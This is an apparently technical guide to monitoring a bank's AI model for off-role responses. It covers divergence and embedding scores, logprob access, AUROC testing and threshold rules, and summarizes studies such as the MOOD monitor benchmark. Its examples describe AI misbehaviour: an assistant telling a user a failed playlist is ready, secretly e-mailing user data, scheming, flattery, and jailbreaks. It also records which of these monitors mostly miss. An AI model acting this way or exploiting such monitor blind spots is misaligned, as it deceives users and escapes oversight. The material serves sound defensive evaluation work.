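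RAINPROOF's stored version loses even more information, including word order, because it averages the distributions across positions before comparing them. If the model gives "recommend" a probability of 0.9 at one position and almost none at the other 99, the averaged distribution gives it about 0.009.

Yan and colleagues found that the divergence can be just as concentrated across the vocabulary. They looked only at the first token of each answer. In the high-divergence samples they inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the JS divergence. Most of these were the beginnings of film titles associated with the identity the conversation had hinted at, rather than common words like "the". Samples chosen for their high divergence may not be typical. Still, if the bank's detector listed the tokens that contributed most to each flag, staff could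 quickly see whether the flag was about advice or phrasing.

Instead of averaging, the bank could use the largest divergence at any position. Like scoring by the highest sentence, this gives long responses more chances to exceed the threshold. The formula also treats all tokens as equally different from one another, so a harmless change in wording can produce a high score. If the deployed model starts with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and the reference does the opposite, the divergence is 1.76 nats, the same as for declining against recommending in the earlier example. An embedding would place the two words close together. Averaging the few largest divergences might be a reasonable compromise, but the bank would need labelled responses to test it.

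### Access to the probabilities

An operator running an open-weight model can read the full token distribution at every position. Providers of closed models reveal much less of it, as values called logprobs (log probabilities), and some have recently withdrawn access they used to offer.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to leave logprobs out of a request unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A bank therefore can't get token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and it has to give up reasoning to get them from the other three.

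Even a permitted request may fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested several earlier GPT-5 models. For some, the API returned the probability of the generated token but gave a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. That single probability would be enough to compute a log ratio, but not KL divergence. However, a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reports successfully requesting 20 alternatives from a small GPT-4.1 model.

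Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for logprobs and always returns an empty field. Because it returns no error message, a detector that treated an empty field as 0 could pass every response.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes an option that returns the log probabilities of the top candidate tokens. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt found that the option worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models, and a forum reply confirmed that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return these values. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests for log probabilities from two preview models had worked until that day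 and then began to fail, which would have disabled any bank's detector that relied on them.

A list of the top 20 tokens from each distribution can be enough for a rough estimate, because a missing token can't be more likely than the last one listed, which limits the error. But Yan and colleagues' 20 tokens were the ones that contributed most to the divergence, not the most likely ones. A token that is likely under one distribution and very unlikely under the other can contribute a lot, but it would appear on only one of the two lists.

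Different tokenizers make KL divergence hard to compute, even with full access. One model may treat "mortgage" as a single token while another splits it into "mort" and "gage", so the first model's probability for the whole word has no direct counterpart in the second. The operator can instead compare the total log probability that each model gives to the same passage, perhaps divided by the number of characters. This avoids matching tokens but gives only a log ratio for the text as written.

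The bank can avoid both problems by using a separate open-weight model as a scorer. It would run each of its assistant's responses through the scorer with and without the bank's system prompt, take the log ratio of each token's probability with the prompt to its probability without it, and average these over the response. Both probabilities come from the same model, so there are no vocabularies to match, and the method works even if the assistant's provider returns only text. A refusal to write a poem should get a high ratio, because the prompt makes it much more likely, and a fund recommendation should get a low one, so the bank would again reverse the sign to get a score.

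The log ratio measures how well the response fits the prompt, as interpreted by the scorer. It can't detect a near miss, where the assistant almost gave an off-role response, because the assistant's own token probabilities aren't available. The scorer also has to follow the prompt itself. If it is as likely to recommend a fund with the prompt as without it, the log ratio will be near 0 for fund recommendations, the breach the bank most wants to catch.

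## Testing whether a score separates off-role from in-role responses

Before the bank chooses a threshold, it should check whether any threshold could work. Staff label a set of responses as in-role or off-role, and the bank plots the scores of the two groups side by side. If the off-role responses mostly score higher, a threshold between the groups will be useful. If the two plots coincide, every threshold flags the same share of both groups, which is no better than flagging responses at random.

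### Plotting the scores by kind of failure

A score can work well for one kind of failure and not at all for another, so each kind needs its own plot. This table gives invented shares for the bank.

| Score | In-role responses | Answers on other subjects | Investment advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 40% | 2% | 42% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 20% | 8% | 22% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 7% | 30% | 8% |
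| Above 0.4 | 3% | 60% | 3% |

The overlap between two groups is the sum of the smaller of their two shares in each row. In-role responses overlap by 20% with answers on other subjects and by 95% with investment advice. Recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most 100% minus the overlap. For answers on other subjects, a threshold of 0.3 reaches that limit, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. For investment advice, the best threshold is 0.1, which catches 75% of the advice but also flags 70% of the in-role responses.

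A single AUROC for all off-role responses would hide this difference, because it is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of test responses of that kind. Suppose 80 of 100 off-role test responses are answers on other subjects, with an AUROC of 0.98, and 20 are investment advice, with an AUROC of 0.55. The combined AUROC is 0.89, which looks good even though the score is barely better than guessing at detecting investment advice, the breach the bank cares about most.

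The in-role responses also need to be split by type. Refusals, replies in other languages and one-line answers may each score well above the rest, but there can be too few of them to notice in a combined plot.

AUROC estimates from small groups are uncertain. With 20 off-role responses of one kind and 500 in-role responses, an AUROC of about 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06. That error is small enough to distinguish a useful score from a useless one, but too large to choose between two similar scores.

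Two controls make the test more trustworthy, and *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The paper tests whether simulated customers with different characters, such as an anxious enquirer and a frustrated complainer, write differently. All eight characters went through the same scenarios with each of five customer-service agents, so the topic couldn't reveal the character. The researchers also shuffled the character labels and repeated the calculation, and the AUROC was about 0.5, as it should be. If a bank gets 0.6 with shuffled labels, there is a mistake in its test.

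### Why the failures have to be realistic

The easiest way to get off-role examples is to use text from another source, such as another company's assistant. Most scores will separate such text from the bank's answers, but this is little evidence that they can detect off-role responses from the bank's own model.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows how misleading easy examples can be. It studies a task related to role detection, in which a detector flags a model's answers to questions when the source documents don't support them. Sinha's main score averages three measures: the embedding distance from the answer to the closest document, a second model's estimate of whether the documents imply the answer, and the share of words in the answer with no close match in the documents.

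For the easy test, Sinha paired documents with plausible answers to different questions on the same topic. These swapped answers scored 0.49 on average, against 0.11 for correct answers, and the two groups didn't overlap. A threshold that caught 96% of the swapped answers produced no false alarms.

Sinha's harder test used errors written by ChatGPT, from the HaluEval collection. The errors scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.30 for correct answers. When set to catch about 95% of the errors, the detector also flagged every correct answer.

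| Method, tested on ChatGPT's errors | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three measures averaged | 94.5% | 100% |
| Embedding distance, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| Two models that estimate whether the documents imply the answer | 93.2% | 57% |
| Three measures averaged, at a higher threshold | 67% | about 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% |

Comparing the embedding detector's false positive rate of 100% with the judge's 7% exaggerates the gap, because the judge caught fewer errors. Sinha estimated the detector's rate at the judge's recall as about 78%, so most of the gap remains. Flagging answers at random would give a rate of 67% at that recall, and the detector did worse than random at every threshold Sinha reports on this collection.

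Sinha reports a 28% overlap between the two groups, which doesn't fit these results. Two bell-shaped distributions with the averages and spreads Sinha reports would overlap by about 89% on the measure used for the bank's table. An operator comparing published overlap figures needs to check how each author calculated them.

The study is small. The judge was tested on only 200 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from 3.4% to 13.7%. On two other collections of real errors, the detector's false positive rates were 50% and 88% at similar recall, but the first rate comes from no more than about 20 correct texts and the second from 65. The errors come from old models such as GPT-3, ChatGPT and Llama 2. The swapped answers and ChatGPT's errors also come from different collections, so the two tests differ in more than the kind of error.

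The explanation should still apply to off-role responses. ChatGPT's errors kept the subject, wording and style of correct answers and changed only a fact, so their embeddings hardly changed. A fund recommendation similarly keeps the bank's subject and style. The numbers don't apply to the bank, because it compares responses with other responses rather than with source documents. A recommendation may also change more of the text than a wrong date does, which would make it somewhat easier to detect.

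Realistic failures are also harder for judges to detect. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can classify whether a response fits a personality description. Mismatches in the easy version paired a response with the opposite description, such as an agreeable reply with a disagreeable character. In the hard version, the reply or the description came from a different trait, such as extraversion instead of agreeableness. GPT-5.4's AUROC as a judge fell from 0.99 on the easy version to 0.78 on the hard one, and plots of the scores from simpler judging prompts show many mismatched responses scoring as high as matched ones. AlignScore, a smaller model that checks whether one text is factually consistent with another, stayed close to chance on both versions. Part of GPT-5.4's drop may come from wrong labels, because an extravert's reply can also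 be agreeable and so fit a description it was labelled as mismatching.

The best examples are real failures from the bank's own logs. However, if 5% of responses are off-role, staff have to read about 1,000 to find 50, and the rarest kinds of failure may hardly appear. To get more, the bank can delete the rule against investment advice from a copy of the system prompt and give the same model real questions about savings. The advice the model writes will have the assistant's usual voice and format. Its answers to the same questions under the full prompt provide a matched in-role group, once staff have checked both sets.

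### The MOOD benchmark

A realistic test should also include failures that nobody anticipated, which is difficult because developers have trained existing safety models on most known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore train their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set that leaves out seven known kinds of failure and a separate test set for each.

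The main monitor is a safety classifier, a language model that Feng and colleagues trained to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Its 85,164 training conversations came from a model that answered ordinary and provocative prompts with varying degrees of harmful intent. A judge model helped sort them into safe and unsafe.

They then added two measures of unfamiliarity to the classifier's score. One is the average perplexity under a model trained on the safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance from those conversations, computed from the classifier's activations at the last token. They gave these measures as much weight as possible without lowering recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation.

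Each method's threshold was set to flag 1% of 2,160 safe test conversations similar to the training data, or about 22 of them. The table gives recall at these thresholds for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
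| Scheming (visible reasoning about a hidden harmful goal) | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice that harms the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
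| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The headline result is a rise in average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but these averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unseen kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, a similar gain from a lower starting point.

The gain also varies between models. With both measures added, average recall rose from 36.0% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5 32B but only from 40.4% to 40.8% for Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues point out that a small Qwen classifier with both measures matched one 20 times its size without them (36.7% against 36.0%). The smallest Gemma model reached 34.8% with both measures, below the largest Gemma model's 40.4% without them.

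No method caught more than a few percent of the insecure code or the false claims about tools. A tool call is an instruction from the model to other software, for example to create a playlist. In one test conversation, the playlist software returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. Tool calls in the training data always succeeded and had the label "safe", so the classifier probably learned to label conversations with tool calls as safe.

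The hidden tool calls are the closest match in MOOD to the bank's fund recommendation. In one of them, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number. The assistant e-mails the user's conversation log and profile to someone else, then correctly answers that 17 is prime. The conversation is ordinary apart from this one forbidden action. The monitor that used both measures caught only 2.2% of such cases.

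Feng and colleagues examined why each measure misses the cases it does. Flattery raises perplexity on many tokens, so the conversation's average rises too. In the tool-call failures, only a few tokens are surprising, so the average barely changes.

To examine Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted a Qwen classifier's activations in two dimensions. The familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling advice fell along the same line, so the distance added little for them. The tool-call failures and insecure code lay farther from the line and had the largest relative gains, but they rose only from almost nothing to a few percent at most. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that its training didn't require. If so, an operator can't recover those distinctions by choosing a better distance.

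The controlling advice is an apparent exception to the pattern. In one example, a user wants to return an item without a receipt, and the assistant recommends lying and making a scene. This is bad advice in a helpful voice, yet the classifier alone caught 83% of such cases, mainly because it had trained on many labelled examples of harmful answers to similar prompts. Adding the two measures of unfamiliarity raised recall by only seven points. This kind of failure was also the least novel of the seven by a judge model's count, which matched 7.8% of the classifier's training conversations to its description, compared with 2.9% or less for the others. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to mistakes by the judge.

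A classifier trained on some kinds of failure doesn't reliably detect others. Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma 2 9B classifier on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for different kinds. Recall was 82% for scheming, 41% for hidden tool calls and 2% for insecure code. The classifier tested on hidden tool calls had been trained on false claims about tools, which are similar.

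Another method had a model rate each conversation against written principles. It caught an average of only 18% across all the test sets, because the model sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, which forced a strict threshold. But it caught 15% of the hidden tool calls, more than any other method. A model that reads the conversation may therefore be better at catching breaches of conduct, although 15% is still poor.

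MOOD reports results for perplexity and Mahalanobis distance only when they are added to a trained classifier, so a bank that uses a distance score alone can't expect these recall figures.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe test conversations into Swahili. Only the language changed, so a perfect monitor would flag almost none of them.

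| Method | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations flagged nearly all of these. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance reduced the share flagged to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%.

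The formula for Mahalanobis distance suggests why so few examples are enough. Suppose Swahili text differs from the average by a fixed offset, and the squared distance due to that offset is D². If a small share p of the reference set has the same offset, the spread in that direction grows, and the squared distance becomes approximately

D² / (1 + pD²)

This can't exceed 1/p, however large D² was at first. With 20 examples in a reference set of, say, 40,000, the limit is 2,000. Typical distances in MOOD are 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so the offset no longer stands out.

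The same limit applies to breaches that staff overlook. If a reference set of 2,000 included 20 fund recommendations, recommending a fund would contribute at most 100 to the squared distance, and later recommendations would be much harder to detect. The 20 Swahili examples also make the detector less sensitive to everything else in Swahili. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so its results don't show how much this lowers recall.

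Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, their nearest-neighbour detector, performs stably across languages, with an AUROC for toxic prompts between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one benchmark. MOOD's result seems to contradict this, but most of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. MOOD measures how often a monitor flags harmless Swahili. T3's test had no separate harmless set for each language, so it couldn't reveal false alarms of this kind.

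T3's AUROC for detecting toxicity was 0.980 in English, about the same as in the other languages, so T3 doesn't rely on the language being unfamiliar. The result doesn't show how T3 would score a harmless question in Japanese.

Three other differences could matter too.

- The embedder. At least one of T3's three embedders, BGE-M3, is multilingual, and such embedders aim to place translations close together. MOOD's distance uses activations from a classifier whose training data contained almost no Swahili. T3 might therefore produce fewer false alarms on translated text, but its published tests don't measure this.
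- The language of the reference set. This explains little, since Ganguly and colleagues describe theirs as English, and MOOD's also contained almost no Swahili.
- The kind of failure. Toxic prompts have distinctive vocabulary that a multilingual embedder can recognise in many languages. MOOD's failures are more varied, and some have no distinctive vocabulary at all.

The bank can answer this question for its own detector by translating a few hundred approved answers and a few off-role responses into the languages its customers use, then scoring them. If the translated approved answers and the off-role responses both score high, the detector is mostly measuring language.

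### How much of the role an embedding captures

Recent work on simulated characters gives some idea of what affects the scores, but hardly any of it compares embedding scores with human labels of whether an assistant stayed in its role.

Embedding similarity tends to reflect a response's subject matter more than its role. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) compared the assistant's text in three sets of simulated conversations, 3,555 conversations in total, with a description of the character and a description of the scenario. In all three sets, the text had a higher cosine similarity to the scenario description.

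Some information about character remains. Luo and Laban found that conversations by the same simulated client tend to be near neighbours in embedding space, though with some pairings of models the nearest neighbour often belonged to a different client. Part of this closeness may come from subject matter, because each client has particular concerns. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026), a cosine-based method assigned 44 messages among five characters and gave the right character an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Accuracy varied by character.

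Konnelly and colleagues' test is more informative about manner because it held the topic fixed. They compared conversations by the cosine between their frequencies of two- to four-character sequences, without using a neural embedder. When the prompts described the simulated customers with adjectives and example phrases, the AUROC for telling the customers apart was near chance on average. It rose to a moderate level for most models when the prompts specified how often to hedge, apologise or use filler words. So a score that needs little compute can detect differences in manner if the differences in the text are large enough.

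The activations may hold more information than cosine similarity can use. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 30 characters to play and compared two ways of identifying the character from the models' activations. One was a nearest-neighbour rule, and the other was a linear classifier, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each coordinate.

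| Method (AUROC) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours by cosine | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| The same, in the 10 directions with most variance | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| The same, in 10 directions learned from labels | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Linear classifier | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Keeping the directions with the most variance made the results slightly worse, while keeping directions learned from labels made them much better. The differences between characters therefore lay mostly outside the directions in which the activations varied most. If the bank's scores for in-role and off-role responses overlap, it should try a linear classifier on the same embeddings before rejecting them. If the classifier separates the two groups on new responses, the overlap came from the distance rule rather than the embeddings.

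These results show only that the information was present before the response began. The researchers recorded the activations after the model had read the conversation so far, so they identified the character the model had been playing but did not test whether its next response would fit. On a different task, judging the sentiment of single sentences, directions learned from labels gave little or no improvement.

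Comparisons with human labels also depend on how well people agree with each other. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people rating whether dialogue was consistent with a character agreed 69% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.06, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No score can reliably match labels this inconsistent. People should agree more often about explicit rules, such as a ban on recommending investments, than about whether someone sounds like an anxious student. The bank can check this by having two staff members label the same hundred responses.

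The evidence for LLM judges is mixed. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) used a judge to check whether simulated users stayed in character. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.90 against human labels. But Konnelly and colleagues cite an earlier test of recognising roles in which the best judge was right about 69% of the time, compared with about 91% for people.

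### Which failures the scores are likely to catch

The scores should work best on off-topic responses. If the bank's assistant solves a fractions problem or writes an essay on philosophy, the response will probably lie far from every approved answer. The likely exceptions are very short answers and answers to off-topic requests that a customer has disguised as banking business.

Changes of language or format are also easy to detect, but they are often harmless. A distance score will probably flag a reply in computer code or Swahili, including a correct reply to a Swahili-speaking customer. To avoid these false alarms, the bank mainly needs a reference set that includes every language and format it allows.

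Manner falls somewhere in between. Extreme flattery, slang or a long lecture affects most of the sentences in a response, so it shifts even an average over the whole response. MOOD's monitors flagged 50% to 60% of the extreme flattery at a strict threshold, although the trained classifier accounted for most of those detections. A slight shift from the bank's tone towards that of a general assistant would be much harder to detect.

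Scoring each sentence separately makes a false claim about identity easier to catch, but "I'm one of the team here at the branch" could still score much like an ordinary greeting. The bank should test a few dozen such sentences before relying on the score.

These scores are most likely to miss forbidden advice given in the assistant's usual voice. Distance scores did very badly on ChatGPT's factual errors and MOOD's hidden tool calls, which both look like ordinary text with one thing wrong. They also did very badly when Ganguly and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts. A classifier trained on labelled investment advice, or a judge given the bank's rules, is more likely to catch such advice. If fund recommendations score no higher than fee answers in the bank's own plots, the bank should use the classifier or the judge for investment advice and keep the distance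 score for the failures it does separate from in-role responses.

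## Setting a threshold without labelled examples

Even a score that ranks responses well needs a threshold, and labelling responses to set one is slow. Several common rules set the threshold from the scores alone. One of them gives a guarantee about false alarms, but none can be used to estimate how many off-role responses the detector will miss.

### What the best threshold depends on

The best threshold minimizes the total loss from errors. Let π be the prevalence of off-role responses, c_M the loss from missing one, and c_F the loss from a false alarm. Let f₁(s) be the density of scores among off-role responses, which is the height of their histogram at score s when the bars are very narrow, and let f₀(s) be the same for in-role responses.

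If the bank raises the threshold slightly from t, it stops flagging the responses that score just above t. The in-role ones are proportional to (1 − π) f₀(t), and each saves c_F. The off-role ones are proportional to π f₁(t), and each adds c_M. Raising the threshold pays as long as the saving is larger than the added cost, so the bank should flag a response with score s only if

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > [(1 − π) / π] × (c_F / c_M)

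This is the likelihood-ratio rule. The left side is how many times more common the score is among off-role responses than in-role ones, and the right side is the minimum ratio that makes a flag worthwhile.

At a prevalence of 0.5%, there are 199 in-role responses for every off-role one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the bank should flag only scores that are more than 199 times as common among off-role responses as among in-role ones. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the scores need only be about 4 times as common. The bank should then flag any response with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being off-role, so nearly all the flags close to the threshold will be false alarms.

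The table shows how far the best threshold can move if both groups of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for in-role responses and 2 for off-role ones.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 3.65 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 1 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
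| 5% | 50 | 0.52 | 93% | 30% |

The AUROC is 0.92 in every row because it depends only on how the score ranks pairs of responses, not on prevalence or costs. If the bank doubled every score, the best threshold would double too, but the AUROC would stay the same. So although a high AUROC is a good reason to look for a threshold, it doesn't help the bank choose its value.

Wang tuned the −0.032 cut-off in Nautilus Compass on an evenly split test set by maximising recall minus the false positive rate, which puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1. By the rule above, at a prevalence of 0.5%, that threshold is best only if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm.

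### One histogram, two best thresholds

The bank can estimate its costs, but it can't see f₀ and f₁ separately without labels. Unlabelled traffic gives only their mixture:

f(s) = (1 − π) f₀(s) + π f₁(s)

More traffic makes the estimate of f more precise but doesn't help split f into its parts. Suppose the bank scores 10,000 responses and somehow knows that 300 are off-role. The invented counts below show two ways those 300 could be distributed. The remaining responses in each row are in-role.

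| Score | All responses | Off-role, if most are off-topic answers | Off-role, if most are fund recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 4,000 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2,000 | 0 | 240 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 700 | 20 | 20 |
| Above 0.4 | 300 | 280 | 10 |

If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 20, the best threshold is 0.4 when most of the off-role responses are off-topic answers. It misses 20 off-role responses and raises 20 false alarms, for a weighted total of 420.

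If most of them are fund recommendations, the high scores come mainly from harmless refusals and unusual questions. A threshold of 0.4 then costs 6,090, slightly more than the 6,000 the bank would lose with no detector. The best threshold is 0.2, which costs 3,330. Flagging only the scores between 0.2 and 0.3 would cost less, 2,960, because the likelihood ratio is highest there, but a single threshold can't select only that range.

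The histogram, the prevalence and the weight given to each kind of error are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can show which threshold is right. Fitting two bell curves to the histogram would produce a threshold only by assuming that the scores follow those curves. Reading ten of the responses that scored above 0.4 would probably be enough to tell which threshold is right.

### Default thresholds in deployed tools

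The quickest threshold to set is a round number or the software's default, but this works only if the number means the same thing for the bank's embedder and texts as it did where it came from. Neither cosine similarity nor KL divergence has such a fixed meaning. The KL values Dongre and colleagues reported for one model differed almost fiftyfold from one table to another.

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to applications that use language models. One of its options interprets a user's message by finding the most similar example message. *Guardrails Configuration* sets the minimum similarity to 0.75 in its sample code, suggests 0.8 for users who get false positives, and adds that "Threshold values are model dependent". The 0.75 is only an example, since the *Complete Configuration Reference* lists no default for this setting.

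Semantic Router, a library from the company Aurelio, uses embeddings to assign each request to one of several routes, or to none if nothing is similar enough. Older versions had a default minimum similarity for every embedder, such as 0.3 for OpenAI's. Aurelio's *Threshold Optimization* shows how poorly a default can work. With four routes and a default of 0.5, the router handled 34.85% of 66 test requests correctly. After Aurelio fitted a separate threshold for each route, ranging from 0.05 to 0.32, the router handled 89.39% correctly. Aurelio fitted and tested the thresholds on the same requests, so accuracy on new ones would probably be lower.

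Seven of the 66 requests belong to no route. According to a comment in the code, they are included "so thresholds don't collapse to zero". Without them, accepting every request would never count as a mistake. The bank would have the same problem if it chose the threshold with the fewest errors on in-role examples alone, because a detector that never flags anything makes no errors on them.

According to Aurelio's *Migrating from 0.x to 1.0*, version 1.0 of Semantic Router has no default threshold, so it now always picks the closest route, however weak the match, unless the user sets one. Aurelio recommends fitting the router on labelled requests first.

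API7 made a similar change to AISIX, a gateway that can block text resembling a list of unwanted examples. Before version 1.0.0, AISIX had a default similarity threshold of 0.75, but new policies must specify a value. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* explains that a similarity score is meaningful only for the embedder that produced it. The guide's example uses a threshold of 0.47, which API7 chose because it falls between the scores of two sample requests.

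API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports a test of this on five embedders in September 2026. With each embedder, API7 compared 75 unwanted English requests and 40 ordinary ones with lists of unwanted examples. The unwanted requests covered subjects such as weapons and illegal drugs, and some of the ordinary requests were on related topics. The last column shows the lowest threshold that blocked no more than 5% of the ordinary requests.

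| Embedder | Highest unrelated request | Highest ordinary request on a related topic | Median unwanted request | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.43 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.47 |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.63 |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.61 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.67 |

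A threshold of 0.55 blocks none of the ordinary requests with text-embedding-3-large and 55% of them with gemini-embedding-001. The old default of 0.75 is above the median score of unwanted requests for all five embedders, so it would have missed at least half of those requests.

The scores of unwanted and ordinary requests still overlap when each embedder has its own threshold. On four of the five embedders, between 44% and 57% of the unwanted requests scored no higher than the highest-scoring ordinary request. At the thresholds in the table, every embedder caught all the close paraphrases of the listed examples, but those four caught only 13% to 40% of the requests with the same goal but unrelated wording. The 13% to 40% rates are each based on only 15 requests.

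NeMo Guardrails has defaults for detecting jailbreaks, and NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains where they come from. One check divides the length of the user's message by its perplexity and flags the message if the result is above 89.79, the average for a collection of known jailbreaks. On NVIDIA's data, this threshold catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks and has a false positive rate of 7.44%. If one message in 200 were a jailbreak, only about 2% of the flags would be correct.

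The other check looks for unusually high perplexity at the start or end of a message. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest value among 50 examples of one automated attack, and reports that the check catches 49 of them with a false positive rate of 0.04%. This result is much better because these attacks score very differently from ordinary messages, but it doesn't measure how well the check catches other kinds of attack. NVIDIA also warns that both checks raise significantly more false alarms on code and non-English text.

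### Rules based on the shape of the scores

Another option is to derive a threshold from the operator's own unlabelled scores. This at least puts the threshold on the right scale.

A popular threshold is the mean score plus three standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.13% of them lie above this point. If they have a longer upper tail, the share can be much larger, such as 1.8% for an exponential distribution. Whatever the distribution, at most 10% of the scores can lie above a threshold computed this way from those same scores. So if the bank computes the threshold from a day's traffic, the detector can flag at most 10% of that day's responses, even if a faulty system prompt has sent half of them off-role.

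For squared Mahalanobis distances, an operator might set the threshold at a percentile of the chi-squared distribution. The distances follow this distribution if the embeddings are normally distributed and the operator knows their true mean and covariance. In 50 dimensions, the 99th percentile is about 76. If the bank estimates the covariance from its two thousand approved answers, this threshold flags about 1.6% of new in-role answers instead of 1%, which is tolerable. In 1,024 dimensions, the 99th percentile is about 1,132, but with the same number of approved answers, new in-role answers have an average squared distance of about 2,100, so the bank would flag nearly all of them. Real embeddings also aren't exactly normal, which adds an error of unknown size.

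Flagging a fixed share of traffic, such as the top 1% of scores each day, requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. It sets the review workload, but the error rates then depend on how many responses are off-role. With 100,000 responses a day, the bank gets 1,000 flags. If 500 responses are off-role, at least half the flags are false alarms. If 5,000 are off-role, the detector catches at most a fifth of them. The number of flags is the same in both cases, so it can't alert the bank to a sudden rise in breaches.

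Rare off-role responses usually don't produce a gap in the score histogram where a threshold could be set. Suppose the scores of on-role and off-role responses follow bell curves with the same spread, the averages are four standard deviations apart, and 0.5% of the responses are off-role. The AUROC is 0.998, yet the histogram falls steadily from its single peak with no gap or second hump. When a gap does appear, it may well separate refusals from answers, or one language from another.

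### A percentile of clean in-role responses

The best label-free rule uses a calibration set that contains only in-role responses. The bank scores them and sets the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99th. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse an exact form of this rule. With n calibration responses, a new response with score s gets the p-value

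p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the response if p is no higher than the target false positive rate. With 1,000 calibration responses and a target of 1%, it flags any response that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose a new in-role response is exchangeable with the 1,000 calibration responses, meaning that any ordering of the 1,001 responses is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance that it ranks in the top ten is 10/1,001, just under 1%. This holds for any embedder and any score, good or bad, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

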